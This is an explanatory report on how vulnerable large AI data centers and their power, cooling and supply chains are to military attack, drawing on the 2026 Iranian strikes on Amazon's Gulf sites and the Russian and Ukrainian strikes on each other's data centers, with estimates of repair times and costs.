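# The vulnerability of AI data centers and their power supply to military attack

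## What is an AI data center, and why would a state attack one?

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings that houses the chips on which developers train and run AI models. The largest draw as much electricity as a big city. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) points out that their fences and cameras exist mostly to stop spies and saboteurs on the ground. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers and What That Does* describes this as the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime. Russia and Ukraine targeted each other's data centers in the autumn. Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*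 reports that a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data center of the web-hosting company MiroHost on September 23, and that Ukrainian drones hit three data centers of the Russian internet conglomerate Yandex in October.

### Training, inference and the cloud

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, counts a set of buildings as one AI data center if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, within 10 km), share an owner or operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. That hardware is mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, or custom chips for the same purpose, such as Google's TPUs. The processing capacity of these chips is called compute.

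Developers use compute for two jobs. The first is training, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. The system takes in text, images or video as small units called tokens, predicts the next token, checks the prediction against the right answer and adjusts its internal numbers. It repeats these steps trillions of times, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*. All the chips in a training run have to share results as they go, so a slow network or a slow supply of data delays the whole run. The final numbers are the model weights, which are stored in files that the developer can copy. During the run, the developer also saves checkpoints, copies of the unfinished run from which the work can resume after a failure.

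Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. Lockwood's *training vs inference* quotes a paper that describes inference as lighter work than training, because each request needs only a one-way pass through the model, on one or a few pieces of data, and so takes fewer chips and less networking between them. After an attack on one site, a developer with a copy of the weights at a second site can send users' requests there, if that site has spare chips. A very large training run is harder to move because few places have a large enough group of chips wired together.

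The consultancy McKinsey, in *The future of AI workloads*, expects inference to take more than half of all AI compute by 2030, and says that it is driving construction in and near cities, where responses reach users faster. However, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a signal from Texas takes about 50 milliseconds to reach Tokyo, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Being close to users therefore seems to matter little for chatbots, though self-driving cars and some games may need shorter delays.

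A cloud data center runs many small, independent jobs, such as websites, email and business software. Microsoft, by contrast, built its Fairwater AI site in Wisconsin with hundreds of thousands of GPUs on a single network so that they work as one supercomputer. The main physical difference is density, because chips that must exchange results quickly have to sit close together. A modern AI rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts. Epoch AI reports that racks in other data centers commonly use about 10 kilowatts. Fans and air conditioners cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so AI sites pipe liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips and release the heat outdoors.

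The two types overlap. AWS runs AI models alongside banking apps, and two of the Yandex sites did both kinds of work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

### How big is a gigawatt?

According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), traditional data centers use 10 to 25 megawatts (MW, or millions of watts), while a large AI site can use more than 100 MW, which is as much as 100,000 households. A gigawatt, or 1,000 MW, is therefore as much as a million households use, and about the average demand of Seattle. A gigawatt of computing hardware would fill somewhat fewer than 10,000 of the dense racks described above.

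One site has probably passed that mark. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, puts the New Carlisle site, which Amazon owns and the AI developer Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 MW. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 follows at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene at 824 MW, and Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements. It expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle. The figures also leave out cooling, which together with other losses adds a fifth or more at peak.

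Most large data centers are much smaller than this. CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity* reports that Harvard researchers found 403 of the biggest American facilities used 82 terawatt-hours in the year to April 2025, an average of about 23 MW each. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that the Yandex site at Kaluga, which the company designed as its largest in Russia, has a capacity of 63 MW. That is about a sixteenth the size of New Carlisle, so the damage from the drone strike at Kaluga is only a loose guide to what a strike on a gigawatt campus (a single site that draws about a gigawatt or more) would do.

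AI sites grew this large because the compute used to train the leading models has been rising about fivefold a year. A developer could split a training run across several sites, and Microsoft is linking its own sites to do this. But links between distant sites add points of failure, and one big site may be cheaper to build than five small ones. In late 2025, Epoch AI's best guess was that single-site training would remain the norm for two more years, but it was far from sure, because splitting the work also lets a company use spare power wherever it is available. According to Epoch AI, the compute at the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip commonly used as a yardstick, in September 2024 and about 760,000 by late May 2026.

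Nobody can hide a project the size of Stargate Abilene. It covers 875 acres, had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, and will cost about $32 billion to build and equip. Its cooling machinery stands outdoors in rows that are visible in satellite images.

### Four kinds of loss

An attack on such a site can cause four kinds of loss, which do not always come together:

- Damage to the building, including the machinery that supplies power and cooling.
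- Loss of service: the websites, payments or AI models that ran there stop responding.
- Loss of data: files that existed only at that site are gone. For an AI developer these could include model weights and checkpoints.
- Loss of long-term capacity to compute: the owner has fewer working chips, or less power to run them, for months or years.

When MiroHost lost its building in Kyiv, only about one customer in twenty felt the effects, Stokel-Walker writes, because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia in case of an attack. A data center belonging to the Russian bank Sberbank was still under construction when Ukraine hit it in mid-October, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. An unfinished site has no customers to cut off and little data to lose, and a Sberbank executive said the strike had not affected operations. The bank may still have lost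 capacity it was counting on.

Whether data is lost depends on where the copies are kept. According to the German broadcaster DW, a fire at a large data center in Strasbourg in March 2021 took down more than 3.6 million websites, and many customers lost their files permanently because their backups were in the same building. In September 2026, AWS concluded that it could not restore data that customers had held only at two of the sites damaged in the Gulf strikes. Most customers had already restarted in other regions from backups or surviving copies.

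Destroyed chips cannot be restored from a backup. Yandex's three supercomputers ran on Nvidia A100s, American-designed chips that Russia will struggle to replace. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, says in mitk.am's Armenian-language article *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր* (2026) that replacement will be difficult because Russia has to import most of the equipment despite sanctions and heavy world demand. In mid-October he cautioned that nobody outside really knew how bad the damage was, but he inferred that it was significant because two of the sites were still offline.

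At a site built for AI, computing capacity is harder to replace than data. Model weights are files, and keeping a second copy elsewhere presumably costs very little compared with a site worth tens of billions of dollars, so a careful developer can avoid losing its data. But while a cloud customer can rent a few servers in another country, a developer that loses chips drawing a gigawatt of power has almost nowhere to find that much capacity again.

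### Four motives

A state might attack an AI data center to stop a rival's AI project. This is the idea behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance through AI. This motive doesn't fit the 2026 strikes well. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the Yandex strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race because Russia trails the United States and China by as much as three to five years, although the loss of chips will probably set Russia back further.

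An attacker with this motive needs to disable the rival's compute permanently, or at least long enough for the rival to lose its lead. A week's outage would set the developer back about a week, plus any work done since the last checkpoint. Even destroying a whole campus might not end the project, because a developer can use several sites. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of six.

A state may also attack a data center because its enemy's military uses it. Iran's Fars News Agency said that the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate and concerned the site's support for the enemy's military and intelligence work. The claim is plausible on its face. Kahn notes that the Pentagon runs some of its networks on the same commercial infrastructure as banks. Several news organizations also reported that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence assessments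 and target identification during the strikes on Iran.

It is doubtful that any of that work ran in the Gulf. Researchers quoted by Georgia Tech said that the United States requires cloud companies to keep government and military data on American soil or on Defense Department bases, and that they knew of no exemption for the Gulf. AWS declined to comment. Other states have followed the same reasoning as Iran. UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war* cites a Bloomberg report that the United States and Israel attacked data centers in Tehran with links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and mitk.am describes the Ukrainian strikes as an attempt to disrupt Russian military planning and communications.

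A temporary outage can be enough to disrupt a military operation if it comes at the right time. But the attacker has to hit the site the military uses, and the military has to have no backup site.

An attacker that wants to cause economic pain needs less from its intelligence services. The journalist David Goldman describes the Gulf strikes as part of a wider Iranian strategy of answering military force with economic damage, which also includes attacks on refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions. The outages in the Emirates disrupted local banking. In Russia, the Yandex strikes caused delays and failures for thousands of businesses and households, including people waiting for food deliveries. Strikes serve this purpose when they interrupt service for many users, either for a long time or often. The threat of more strikes adds to the damage, since insurers in the Gulf have raised their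 prices and cloud customers may ask for assurances that no operator can give.

Retaliation in kind requires the least damage. The Council on Foreign Relations presents the Yandex strikes as a reply to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, and an anonymous senior official familiar with the operation told reporters that the Ukrainians wanted to show Russia that both sides could do this. According to Goldman, the United States likewise answered Iran's attacks by hitting an Iranian data center. The damage has to be visible and the target has to resemble the one the enemy struck, but how long the servers stay down matters less.

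These motives overlap, and outsiders mostly have to infer them from official claims and the choice of target, both of which are weak evidence. Georgia Tech's article raises the possibility that the Gulf data centers were targets of convenience. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain. The four that struck data centers were a small share of those that got through, and others hit airports and hotels. Large, fragile buildings without air defenses of their own may have been easy to hit.

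Whether a data center is vulnerable depends on the attacker's motive, because different motives call for different results. The Kyiv strike left a ruined building and a column of black smoke, which is enough for revenge, but it largely failed as a blow to the economy because about 95% of customers were unaffected. A day without power at a gigawatt campus could cause no visible damage but cut off a great many users and set an AI project back by about a day.

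## What does a gigawatt campus depend on, and how long do repairs take?

A gigawatt campus needs constant electricity and cooling. On-site equipment can cover a short failure of either. Repairs take months or years when a damaged machine has no spare and a factory has to build a new one.

### From the power line to the chip

Electricity reaches a campus over high-voltage transmission lines, because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current and so loses less energy as heat. At a substation, large power transformers lower the voltage. Manufacturers build them to order, and one can weigh hundreds of tons. Switchgear (cabinets of switches and circuit breakers) then divides the power among the buildings and cuts off any circuit that develops a fault. Smaller transformers near each hall lower the voltage again, to about 480 volts in the United States.

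*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the path, from the building to the chip. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries with its own electronics, takes over if the supply to the building fails. Power supplies at the racks convert alternating current to direct current, usually at 48 volts, and converters on the circuit boards lower that to about one volt at the chip. A rack that draws a megawatt would need about 20,000 amps at 48 volts. Copper bars for that much current would be impractically thick, so the industry is moving to 800 volts.

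Operators install spare equipment at most of these stages. The cheaper approach, called N+1, is to install one more unit than the load needs, such as five transformers where four would do. The campus can then lose one transformer and still run at full power, but if it loses two, it has to switch off about a quarter of its load until a replacement arrives. The more expensive approach, called 2N, is to build two complete paths and connect every rack to both. Engineers plan this spare equipment around ordinary breakdowns, which usually affect one machine at a time, so it offers less protection against a fire or flood that affects several at once.

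A campus that only trains models may have less backup power than a bank's data center, because a training run can wait for the power to come back, while people using a chatbot or a payment system mostly can't. Song and colleagues cite an estimate that a megawatt-hour used for interruptible work, such as training, is worth less than a tenth as much to an operator as one used to serve customers with a service guarantee.

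### When the grid supply fails

According to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), data centers typically aim to have power for 99.999% to 99.9999% of the year. That allows somewhere between five minutes and half a minute of outage. In advanced economies, the grid itself fails for a few minutes a year in the best places and for five to ten hours in the worst, so operators need backup to cover the difference. After a grid failure, things normally happen in this order:

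- In the first fraction of a second, the UPS batteries take over and the chips keep running. These batteries usually last for several minutes.
- Within about a minute, diesel generators start up and take the load from the batteries.
- For the next hours and days, the generators run for as long as they have fuel. Many operators store enough for a day or two and have contracts for deliveries after that.

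If the generators don't start, the batteries run down and the chips stop, normally without physical damage. Once power is back, the operator has to restart the cooling, check the equipment and bring the racks up in stages, which can take hours at a large site.

Full diesel backup for a gigawatt campus seems realistic for a day or two, but not for a month. A generator burns about a quarter of a liter for each kilowatt-hour, so a gigawatt of load would need about 250,000 liters an hour. That is six million liters a day, or about 200 road tankers, and in wartime the army, hospitals and farms would want the same fuel. An operator could make the fuel last longer by pausing training and running only the cooling, the storage and the most important inference.

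Batteries run down even faster. Supplying a gigawatt takes about 83 megawatt-hours of storage for five minutes and 24,000 for a day. The IEA reports that data centers worldwide had about 5 GW of batteries in addition to their UPS units in 2025, and it expects 20 to 25 GW by 2030. These batteries mainly smooth out sudden changes in demand, which occur because thousands of chips in a training run start and stop calculating together. In one documented case, a block of chips went from drawing 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second.

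### On-site gas

Some developers are building their own gas power plants, mainly because a grid connection can take five to ten years. The largest site so far to have run mainly on its own generation, in Tennessee, started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines. It cut back on them when a 150 MW grid connection came online, with 150 MW of batteries as backup. The IEA expects on-site gas capacity at data centers to reach 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States.

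A private plant can carry the load indefinitely, as long as gas arrives and enough turbines work. Each turbine is available for only 85% to 95% of the year because of breakdowns and maintenance, so a 1 GW data center needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, or more, to be reliable enough. It also needs batteries, because turbines derived from aircraft engines take about five minutes to reach full output after starting, which is far too slow to follow changes in the chips' power demand.

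A site with its own gas-fired power plant depends on the gas network instead of the electricity grid. At the 40% efficiency the IEA assumes, a gigawatt of output burns nearly six million cubic meters of gas a day. That much gas is hard to store on site, so it comes by pipeline. Extra turbines protect against independent breakdowns, but if they all draw on one pipeline, an interruption stops them all. The IEA suggests using turbines that can also burn liquid fuel stored on site, or adding a separate set of diesel generators. A campus is better off with both a grid connection and its own plant than with only one of them, provided that each can carry the load alone.

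### Getting the heat out

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. Liquid coolant carries this heat from the chips to a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger. There the heat passes into a second loop of liquid, which runs through the building to machines outdoors. These may be chillers (which work like large refrigerators), cooling towers (which evaporate water) or dry coolers (which blow outside air over coils).

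The choice of cooling equipment affects what else the site depends on. Removing a gigawatt of heat by evaporation alone would use about 36 million liters of water a day. Dry coolers use almost no water, but they can't cool the liquid below the outside air temperature, so a site in a hot climate may also need chillers, which use a lot of electricity. Cooling takes 10% to 20% of a data center's power, according to Song and colleagues, and the backup supply has to run the pumps and fans as well as the chips.

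If the pumps stop while the chips keep working, the chips can get hot enough to shut down within minutes. A current AI rack gives off about 130 kilowatts, enough to heat 100 liters of water by about 19°C in one minute. The chips slow down as they get hotter and switch off before they reach a temperature that would damage them, so a cooling failure normally leaves the hardware intact. A complete power cut is less likely to overheat the chips, because they stop producing heat when the pumps stop.

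Operators install spare pumps and outdoor cooling units, and some keep a tank of chilled water for the minutes it takes the chillers to restart. If some of the outdoor units fail, the site can usually run at reduced power, and on a cold day it might still run at full power.

### What a sudden stop costs

When the power or cooling fails for long enough, a training run stops and the developer loses all progress since the last checkpoint. If the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, the loss is at most an hour and averages 30 minutes, which is about 0.02% of a 90-day run.

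The chairman of Foxconn, a large manufacturer of AI servers, has estimated the running costs of a gigawatt site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. His estimate, reported in Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, is $1.3 billion a year for electricity and about six times that for depreciation, the value that the hardware loses as it ages. Together these come to about $1 million an hour. The average stop would therefore waste roughly half a million dollars of work, plus the cost of the time it takes to restart.

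Saving more often reduces the loss, but the chips may have to wait while the system writes the file. If a save takes *s* minutes, the developer saves every *T* minutes, and something fails every *M* minutes on average, then the run loses a share of its time of about

*s*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*).

The first term is the time spent saving and the second is the work lost in failures. The sum is smallest when *T* = √(2*sM*). If a save takes one minute (*s*) and a failure occurs every eight hours (*M*), the best interval is about 31 minutes. Chips and cables break often enough in large training runs that developers need checkpoints even in peacetime.

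Sending copies of checkpoints, the saved states of a model during training, to another site looks feasible. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights might take up about 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit link would move to another city in about 19 minutes. A developer that sends a copy off-site every few hours would lose a few hours of work even if the whole campus burned down.

The lasting losses are therefore hardware and time. Even undamaged chips lose value while the power is out, by about $650 million a month for a gigawatt campus, based on Foxconn's figures.

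### Fire, smoke and water

If an explosion starts a fire at one end of a building, fans and air ducts can carry smoke to the other end and ruin chips there. Burning cable insulation often gives off hydrogen chloride, which forms an acid with moisture and corrodes the thin metal contacts on circuit boards. Soot can conduct electricity and cause short circuits. Corrosion continues after the fire is out, so a server that starts normally the next day may fail weeks later.

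Water from sprinklers and fire hoses can short-circuit live equipment, and it leaves minerals and corrosion on equipment that is switched off. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that fire suppression caused additional water damage at AWS sites after the Gulf strikes. Lithium-ion batteries make fires worse because they burn very hot, give off toxic gas and can reignite hours later, so firefighters may need to use water for a long time.

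Specialists can save some equipment if they dry and clean it quickly, but the owner must then decide whether to trust it. A web-hosting company can put a doubtful server back to work and move its customers if it fails. In a training run, however, one faulty chip can hold up thousands of others, so an AI developer has more reason to throw doubtful hardware away. A room with 100 racks contains over $900 million of equipment at Foxconn's price of about $9.1 million a rack. Fire walls between halls, separate battery rooms and separate air supplies limit how much of a campus one fire can ruin.

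### What a campus costs

Chips and the servers around them probably make up about two-thirds of the cost of a campus. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates $44 billion for each gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion going to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else. Foxconn's estimate of up to $47 billion is based on 3,557 racks, which would cost about $32 billion, or 69% of the total. In *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), the research firm Bernstein estimates a lower total of $35 billion. It puts computing hardware at $3.4 million per rack and physical infrastructure at $2.5 million, so hardware is about 58% of the cost. Nvidia estimates a total of $50–60 billion.

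The estimates differ partly because they define a gigawatt differently. If it includes cooling and other overheads, less power is left for servers, and Epoch AI's estimate falls to about $30 billion. The estimates are also based on prices for different generations of chips.

The IEA expects energy equipment to take 20% of all data center investment from 2026 to 2030. That equipment includes grid connections, power generation, backup generators and UPS units. If hardware takes two-thirds, a little over a tenth is left for buildings, cooling and land. This figure is rough because the sources divide the costs differently.

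### How long replacements take

The average wait for a large power transformer was 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, in a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025 (POWER, *Transformers in 2026*). The average was 144 weeks for the transformers that raise the voltage of a power plant's output, which a campus with its own gas plant may also need. The IEA gives two to three years for transformers. pv magazine USA reported in May 2026 that analysts at PwC put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. Switchgear is quicker, at an average of 44 weeks in Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025).

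Patrick Tarver, a broker who sells transformers, disputes that there is a shortage. He told POWER that he could deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class within 12 to 14 months, and that utilities wait longer because they only buy from suppliers they know. He has an interest in saying so, and his count starts only when the buyer has approved the engineering drawings. But if he is even partly right, an owner willing to use an unfamiliar supplier could get a transformer much sooner than the survey average. Manufacturers are also adding factories. Siemens Energy expects to start production at a plant in North Carolina in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy's new plant in Virginia should become the largest in the United States by 2028.

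Getting a new gas turbine takes about five years. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW of turbines a year, and according to the IEA their backlog is growing. A campus that lost its own power plant might therefore do better to look for a grid connection or rent smaller generators than to wait for replacements.

The main limit on the supply of AI chips in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027, partly because a new memory factory takes about two years to bring into operation. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post by currentclimatedp, reports that the agency estimates the wait for high-end memory at one to two years. Analysts cited by the IEA think current production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year, so replacing a gigawatt of chips would take about two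 weeks of the world's output. Other companies have already ordered those chips, so the owner would have to outbid those companies, persuade a government to step in, or wait.

War can also slow chip production. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling and keeping equipment free of contamination, until the 2026 conflict damaged its plants and partly closed the Strait of Hormuz. Manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea, which had been buying more than half of their helium from the Gulf, turned to stocks and other suppliers. The supply of electrical equipment is also vulnerable. China has about 99% of the manufacturing capacity for the most common type of grid battery and refines 99% of the world's gallium, which is used in some newer power electronics. In a war with China, an American operator would presumably lose both supplies.

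A new data center typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, according to Song and colleagues, and replacing a destroyed building may take as long. Work on the grid takes five to ten years, but most of that is for new lines and new connections, so a campus whose lines and substation survive shouldn't have to repeat it.

These waiting times overlap because the owner can order everything in the same week, so the slowest item determines when the site is back at full power. On peacetime schedules, a campus that had to replace a hall, its transformers and its chips would need about two to four years.

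Repairs could take much less time than the lead times for new equipment. Those lead times apply to new orders, but a company that is building several campuses already has transformers, switchgear and chips on order and can send some to the damaged site, although this delays another campus. Partial service can also return long before full service if some of the halls and transformers still work. However, repairs could take longer if crews can't work safely, ports are closed or the site is attacked again, because factories' lead times don't include those delays.

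## What did Iran's strikes on Gulf data centers do?

Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain on March 1 and 2, 2026. Most customers restarted in other countries, but some permanently lost data, and in mid-November Amazon still listed nearly all of its UAE services as disrupted.

### March 1 and 2

AWS divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with separate power and networking, so that a region can lose one zone and keep running. The UAE region has three zones.

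At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, "objects" hit a data center in one of these zones and started a fire, according to notices AWS (2026) posted on its public dashboard. The fire department shut off the power, including the backup generators, while it put out the fire. Diesel generators can power a site when the grid fails, but running electricity through a burning building would have been unsafe.

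For the next 17 hours, the region mostly kept working. AWS sent traffic to the other two zones and said that customers who ran their applications across several zones were unaffected. On the morning of March 2, a second UAE zone lost power, and a zone in Bahrain failed at almost the same time. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the Bahrain notices, shows that AWS began investigating in Bahrain about three minutes before it reported the new problem in the UAE. This suggests a single wave of attacks, although notices can lag behind the damage.

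About 36 hours after the first hit, Amazon said for the first time that drones were responsible. It said drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain.

*İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu*, a Turkish-language article from the Iranian news agency ABNA, reports that Iran claimed responsibility and said the sites supported American military activity. Amazon's statement didn't name Iran or suggest a motive. Amazon hasn't confirmed any military use, and the researchers Georgia Tech quoted doubted it. ABNA also reports that all three of Amazon's data centers in Bahrain are destroyed. Amazon has said only that the damage spread over more than one zone and that it can't restore access.

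### The damage inside

The strikes damaged the buildings' structure and interrupted their power supply, and in some cases the water used to fight the fires did further damage. Amazon has published few other details.

Business Insider obtained an internal Amazon document that gives a fuller account. Centrum.cz's Czech summary, *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, says that one UAE site took a direct hit, which put 14 racks of servers out of operation and affected five more. Water got into the building and the cooling failed. A second site suffered an indirect hit and a smaller fire, whereas Amazon had said publicly that drones struck two sites directly.

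Nineteen racks is a small number for a large data center. The count may be early, and water or smoke could have ruined other servers later. But if it is roughly right, most of the outage came from the loss of things all the racks shared, such as power, cooling and safe access for staff.

### Why three zones were not enough

Amazon designed S3, its main storage service, to survive the total loss of one zone, and S3 kept working after the first strike. After the second zone failed, customers' attempts to store and retrieve files failed at high rates.

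DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, also failed. A database of this kind typically keeps a copy in each of three zones and accepts a change once two of them have recorded it. When only one zone is left, no second copy can confirm the change, so the database has to stop or risk keeping false records.

Spare capacity ran out as well. If three zones share the work equally, losing one increases the load on each of the others by 50%, and losing two triples the load on the last. For a time customers couldn't launch new servers anywhere in the UAE region, even in the zone that the drones had missed. The web console they use to manage their systems also broke down when many of them needed it to move those systems out of the region. It was working again by March 3.

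This design assumes that zones fail independently. Suppose that each of three zones has a 1% chance of being out of action for a long time in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%,

or about once in 3,400 years. Now suppose instead that there is a 1% chance of a military attack on the region, and that half of such attacks disable two zones. The chance of losing two is then 0.5%, about 17 times as high. These percentages are only illustrative, but an enemy who can reach one zone can usually reach the next, because zones typically lie within about 100 km of each other. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, likewise blames simultaneous damage at several sites for the failure of the usual redundancy.

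Christian also describes the disruption as global, which seems too strong. Fortune (2026) reported on March 3 that it appeared to be localized and limited, unlike earlier AWS outages in which faulty software spread around the world. Amazon's dashboard listed CloudFront, its worldwide content delivery network, at the mildest of three severity levels, which fits Fortune's account better.

### Who recovered, and who lost data

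Customers with a copy of their data elsewhere could recover quickly. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced a full recovery the next day, according to Centrum.cz. The business news site EnterpriseAM lost its website, moved to another AWS location and filled in the missing data by hand from its office computers. It reported in March that Careem, the food delivery company Talabat and several payment and trading apps were also running again. The software company Kong's incident log, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), shows that almost all of its services were working from a backup region by March 5.

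Customers in Bahrain had more time because only one zone failed on March 2, and AWS began advising them to move out. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report, says that most did so before a second zone failed and the whole region became unavailable.

Accounts of that second failure differ. Amazon dates it to April, but a customer's log kept by IsDown (2026), a service that tracks outages, shows trouble in a second Bahrain zone by March 24. Centrum.cz reports drone activity affecting the region that day and a fire on April 1 at a facility linked to AWS. The Financial Times learned of the fire from a person familiar with the situation. The March and April events may be separate incidents. Amazon's *AWS Bahrain Region disrupted by ongoing conflict* attributes the disruption to the war but does not specify whether anything hit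 a building.

On September 15, AWS announced that it had exhausted every option for restoring data that customers hadn't moved out of Bahrain. It also couldn't restore data held only in the first UAE zone to fail, but keeping data in a single zone was a known risk. The Bahrain loss is more serious for anyone who relies on a cloud provider's redundancy, because even data that AWS had spread across several zones there couldn't be recovered.

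Amazon hasn't published how many customers lost data or how much they lost.

### Eight months of repairs

Amazon's estimates of the repair time grew as its staff learned more about the damage:

| Date (2026) | What Amazon expected |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Recovery in the UAE within hours |
| March 2 | At least a day in both countries |
| March 3 | A prolonged recovery, with no date |
| April 30 | Several months before the UAE region returns to normal |
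| September 15 | Replacement of UAE equipment, with news "in the coming months"; a further update on Bahrain in early 2027 |

Little public information is available about the repairs because AWS began sending its updates directly to affected customers on March 3. Third-party trackers can also be misleading. Pingoru's page has marked the Bahrain incident as resolved since April 21. MongoDB, a database company whose service runs on AWS, also labeled its incident log, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), "resolved", but explained on September 3 that it had only wanted to tidy up its status page. Its customers' systems in Bahrain were still not operational.

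As of November 13, AWS listed all but five of about 140 services in the UAE region as disrupted. A disrupted service may be unreliable but still working, since AWS said in April that some customers' systems in the UAE were still running normally. ABNA, citing a similar count by the Wall Street Journal, therefore goes too far in concluding that more than 96% of the services are not working. The five exceptions are little evidence of repair, because they are mostly worldwide services such as CloudFront that don't depend on the UAE sites.

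Eight months is not especially long for this kind of work. A new large transformer takes two years or more to arrive even in peacetime, and Amazon has had to work in a war zone. The Strait of Hormuz was still closed at the end of April, and according to Centrum.cz, shipping and insurance costs have risen for heavy electrical and cooling equipment. Amazon may also have been reluctant to install expensive new machines while another attack was possible.

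### Iran's threats

In late March, the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies they might attack, including American technology giants and the Emirati AI company G42. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video. G42 is building the $30 billion, one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle and other American partners, as the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus.

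The video included a map of the supposed site and a boast that Iran could see everything. Two sources told Reuters that the location was correct. The site was near an air base hosting American troops, and its location had not been publicly known. Iran had therefore found the site, or guessed its location correctly, before the first data halls opened.

Iran widened its threats in October. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish those who help AI companies that Iran considers complicit in attacks on it. He told governments, funds and firms in the region not to give these companies money, land or energy. This would put pressure even on banks and power companies that own no data centers. He didn't explain how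 the authority would work, and it may be only a slogan, but Iran's strikes in March make any Iranian threat harder to dismiss.

### A campus in pieces

The UAE is considering a different design for the five-gigawatt campus, which was originally planned for a single site of 26 square kilometers. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a September 11 Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites six people familiar with the matter. Four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country.

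Officials are also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, more backup power and cooling, and underground halls. They might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast. The first phase should go ahead at its existing site with some added protection, so only the capacity beyond the first gigawatt would be spread out.

G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details for security and resilience. OpenAI also reported good progress. Neither reply contradicts Reuters, because the first phase can be on schedule while officials redraw the later ones. Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to a final plan or what the changes would cost. Iranian outlets have exaggerated the report. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for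 its AI mega-campus* presents the redesign as a settled decision, and ABNA says the project is fully suspended.

Dispersing the campus would limit how much one attack could destroy, but it would also mean more substations, cooling plants and places to guard. The loss in computing performance would depend on what the campus is used for. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the first phase will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to advanced AI models. That work is inference, which would lose less performance from being spread over many sites than a very large training run would.

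### Insurance and investment

Construction on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued since the strikes, according to Tahir Gok, a consultant on digital infrastructure in the region, and other analysts who spoke to EnterpriseAM. Some projects are late, partly because of the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and partly because builders worldwide are competing for the same equipment.

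Insurance costs have risen sharply. Insuring a $30 billion campus at its full value would cost an extra $300 million a year for each percentage point added to the annual premium rate. That is nearly a quarter of what Foxconn estimates a gigawatt site spends on electricity each year, so a large enough increase could cancel out much of the savings from cheap Gulf energy.

Gok said that at the beginning of the year he would have called the Middle East one of the strongest data center markets, ahead of Europe in growth. By October his advice was to "wait and see". Two Egyptian companies have committed $400 million in initial capital to data centers, and according to EnterpriseAM, Egypt hopes to take business from the Gulf.

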